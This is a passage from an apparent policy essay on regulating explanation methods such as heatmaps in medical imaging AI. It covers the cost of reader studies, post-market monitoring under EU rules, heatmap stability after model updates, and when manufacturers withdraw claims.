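Lago and colleagues come closest to a full programme for devices. They add a scorecard that lists the explanation method, its intended users, its known failures and its test results. They set no pass marks because they think these should depend on the application. Their paper is a research proposal by agency staff, not FDA policy.

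*Closing the trust gap in medical imaging AI* describes a 2026 framework in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* that, like the FDA staff's, starts with technical tests. Developers first establish that an explanation is robust, then match it to the clinical task and adapt it to local users. *Before the Clinic* likewise treats technical checks as preparation for user studies, not a substitute for them. The proposals broadly agree that user testing is necessary but should come last. They disagree mainly about where plausibility belongs.

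None of the four proposals in the table requires a sham control or a minimum number of wrong outputs for approval. Without these requirements, a manufacturer could run a small study of mostly correct outputs and honestly report that its explanation helped.

### Cost, and the option of removing the explanation

Small companies will object that they can't afford to produce this evidence. The enriched study above would take about 213 hours of reading for four versions, and the company would also have to pay to find films with confirmed diagnoses. A large manufacturer could easily pay for this, but it might be a serious expense for a company with one product.

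Companies can avoid much of this cost if regulators match the evidence they require to the claim being made. Tests of faithfulness and localisation use stored images, so they need only computing time and some outlines drawn by radiologists. A company needs the reader study only if it relies on clinicians to catch the software's errors. Lago and colleagues put the human tests last partly to save resources, since a heatmap that fails on stored images doesn't need human testing.

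Regulators could also share the expense. A public body could keep a library of films with confirmed diagnoses, withhold it from developers, and run each new product on it. Each product's errors on those films would provide the wrong outputs for its reader study. The body could recruit readers for several companies at once. It would have to refresh the library regularly, because companies that submit repeated versions could gradually learn how to score well on it.

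A company that sells an interpretable model doesn't need to test whether a separate explanation is faithful to it, but still has to find out whether clinicians use the model well. Such a model can perform well, though a less interpretable one may do better. When Alattal and colleagues predicted heart attacks from 22 variables in synthetic patient records, logistic regression, which is interpretable, had an area under the curve of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for a neural network. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is harder to follow, did best at 0.96.

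Manufacturers might respond to strict tests by removing their explanations. Losing most heatmaps would matter little, since they have helped little in experiments. Losing explanations that present evidence for and against a diagnosis would matter more, since these looked promising in small studies. Developers might stop working on them if it were cheaper to bring a plain score to market.

If a manufacturer's safety case depends on radiologists noticing wrong outputs, regulators should require a reader study showing that they do, whether the screen shows a heatmap or only "pneumonia, 83%". A manufacturer that removed the heatmap would no longer have to test its faithfulness, but would still have to study how people respond to errors. Manufacturers would therefore have a reason to include explanations that improve the study's results.

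A manufacturer might label a heatmap "for information only". If most users in a usability test still think the red patch shows why the software reached its result, the manufacturer should have to provide evidence that it does.

### Checking explanations after approval

Hospitals can't tell whether an explanation is getting worse unless they know how good it was at the start, and public documents rarely provide that information. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) examined FDA summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles, including explainability, robustness and fairness. Of these summaries, 24.7% had no evidence on any of the principles, and none covered all six. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more evidence than the summaries contain, but hospitals can't use it unless they can see it.

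*AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) presents the European Society of Radiology's recommendations for monitoring AI devices in use, in twelve statements that a panel of 14 experts agreed on. The panel recommends that manufacturers publish baseline accuracy with a measure of uncertainty, such as a 95% confidence interval, and give hospitals a performance review roughly every 6 to 12 months. It also recommends that hospitals collect data through a shared system instead of relying on individual doctors to volunteer reports.

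The twelve statements concern the device as a whole, but they would be easy to extend to explanations. The baseline could include the share of planted features the heatmap highlighted, its hit rate, and the share of wrong outputs that readers rejected. Both the MDR and Article 72 of the AI Act already require manufacturers to collect data on their devices in use. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two laws overlap for a prostate cancer device.

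The log for each patient should record the software's output, the explanation on the screen, whether the reader opened it, the final decision, and the later diagnosis. The diagnosis is needed because the number of overrides doesn't show how many were correct. If the software is wrong for 50 of 1,000 patients and readers override it 60 times, they may have caught 40 errors and overruled 20 correct outputs, or caught 10 errors and overruled 50 correct outputs. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could be too short for diseases that take longer to appear.

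*Guiding AI in radiology*, an earlier set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology, calls for infrastructure to track AI use and its harmful effects on patients. It suggests the planned European Health Data Space could eventually provide this. Pooling data across hospitals would matter especially for explanations, because a single hospital may need years to collect 200 confirmed errors from one product.

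### Updates to the model or the explanation

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) measured how far a heatmap can move while the diagnosis stays the same. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including tuberculosis and COVID-19. They then compared each network's heatmaps from an early stage of training with those from a later stage, after they had adjusted more of its layers. They used only the 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so corrected mistakes couldn't explain a change. The table gives the overlap between the earlier and later maps, where 1 means identical highlighted areas.

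| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

Which network was most stable depended on the heatmap method. For InceptionV3 on COVID-19 images, the overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM but 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

Elangovan and Ting therefore want manufacturers to name the explanation method in regulatory submissions, and to validate it again if they change it. That seems right, and the same should apply to settings such as the colour threshold. Their experiment is less useful for deciding how much change is acceptable, because it compared two stages of training, which may differ more than two releases of a finished product. A heatmap that has changed may also still accurately reflect how the model reached its output.

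After an update, the manufacturer should repeat the faithfulness and localisation tests, not just check that the new maps resemble the old ones. If the highlighted areas have moved noticeably, it should also show the new display to some readers. Requiring a full reader study for every minor release would discourage useful updates. In the US, manufacturers can agree some changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan could specify which test results would trigger a new reader study.

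### Withdrawing a claim

The manufacturer should decide before launch what result would make it withdraw a claim. Suppose it told hospitals, based on a study, that radiologists with the heatmap reject 60% of wrong outputs. After two years, hospitals have confirmed 200 wrong outputs, of which radiologists rejected 80, or 40%. The 95% confidence interval is about 33% to 47%, so chance can't plausibly explain the shortfall. The claim is wrong in practice whether the cause is the heatmap, heavier workloads, or radiologists having been more alert in the study because they expected errors.

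If the manufacturer listed the heatmap as a safeguard in its risk file, it has to do more than remove a sentence from the brochure. It has to recalculate the risk and find another safeguard, such as hiding the output until the radiologist has recorded a finding. It also has to tell the hospitals, because some may have stopped doing a second reading based on the old figure.
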